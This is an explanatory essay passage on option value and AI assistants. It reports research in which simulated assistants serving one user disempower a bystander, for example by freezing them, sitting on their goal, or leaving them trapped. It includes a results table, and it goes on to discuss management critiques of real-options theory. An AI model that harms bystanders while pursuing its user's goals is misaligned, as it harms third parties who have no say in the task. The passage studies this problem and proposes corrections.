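An assistant can also keep one person's options open by closing off someone else's. If it holds seats on both Thursday and Friday until the traveler decides, another passenger may be unable to fly. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) describes a scheduling assistant that keeps reserving scarce meeting rooms for a manager, which makes it harder for everyone else to meet.

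They tested this in simulated five-by-five grids, where an assistant could move boxes to help a user while a bystander pursued a separate goal. They trained some assistants to maximize the user's empowerment and others to help with the user's inferred goal. An assistant counted as disempowering the bystander if the bystander's actions had less influence on where the bystander ended up than with an assistant that acted at random. The table shows how often this happened in 100 layouts for each type of assistant.

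| What the assistant could do | Maximizes the user's empowerment | Infers the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push adjacent boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull adjacent boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

In one layout, the assistant moved onto the bystander's goal and stayed there. In another, the bystander started trapped in a corner, and the assistant left them there because freeing them wouldn't help the user. Assistants that inferred the user's goal often froze the bystander when they could, perhaps because this kept the bystander out of the user's way. The empowerment calculation already assumed that the bystander would move at random, which may have reduced the benefit of freezing them.

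These percentages include even the smallest losses of influence, so they don't measure how badly bystanders fared. But the differences between the two columns show that the harm depends on both the surroundings and what the designer rewards.

Economists usually account for harm of this kind by subtracting it from the value of the action that causes it. If holding a second seat is worth 2 to the traveler but harms another passenger by 5, the assistant should release the seat. Yang and colleagues tried a version of this by rewarding the assistant for the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. In 106 layouts where an assistant that served only the user had disempowered the bystander, the new reward increased the bystander's empowerment in 52 percent and made no significant difference in the others. It also reduced the number of goals the user reached. The sum weights the two people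 equally, but other weights are possible, and option theory cannot determine how much a stranger's options should count against the user's. An assistant may also not know who the bystanders are.

### When nobody can say that an option has failed

In *What Is Not a Real Option*, Adner and Levinthal (2004) argue that the theory doesn't fit many decisions inside firms either. With a financial option, the share price moves without the holder's help, everyone can observe it, and the option expires on a known date. But when a firm develops a new technology, its own work changes what the project is worth and may reveal uses that nobody had considered.

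A project is hard to stop when no result can prove that it has failed. A product that fails in one market might succeed in another, or after another year's work. Most such projects also have no expiry date. Executives who hold a portfolio of projects can tolerate losing one, but the careers of the managers running it may depend on its survival. At one technology company, managers described a "death row" of projects that the firm had decided to end but that kept getting reprieves.

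An option is worth much less if its holder won't abandon it. In the earlier example of a factory that takes a year to build, starting now was worth $582 and waiting $574 when widgets would sell for either $200 or nothing. But if managers would finish the factory even when widgets were worthless, starting now would be worth only $264. A 3 percent chance that they would finish it anyway makes waiting better.

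Adner and Levinthal recommend fixing a project's goals, milestones and deadline in advance, but admit that this can make a firm miss valuable discoveries. In *Real Options as Engines of Choice and Heterogeneity*, McGrath, Ferrier and Mendelow reply that fixed criteria ignore what the firm learns along the way, and that a firm can change a project's size or direction instead of ending it. They describe a team that planned a large investment in Bluetooth, a short-range wireless technology, but switched to small paid projects that tested its assumptions cheaply. The firm later merged the venture into an existing business. They argue that firms that can't stop projects are managing them badly, and that the theory is not at fault. In *Real options and real tradeoffs* (2004), Adner and Levinthal answer that this treats a strategic trade-off as merely a problem of implementation, since the rules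 that make it easy to stop also limit what a firm can discover.

This criticism matters less for an assistant booking a ticket, because the choices are known, the flight has a departure date and a refusal to buy is easy to recognize. It matters much more for an assistant helping someone plan a career. Looking into a nursing course may suggest a career in medical research that neither the person nor the assistant had considered, so the assistant can't calculate in advance what the search is worth. A poor result also doesn't show that the search should end. The person could limit the assistant to three careers and two weeks of research, at the risk of missing a fourth that would have suited them better.
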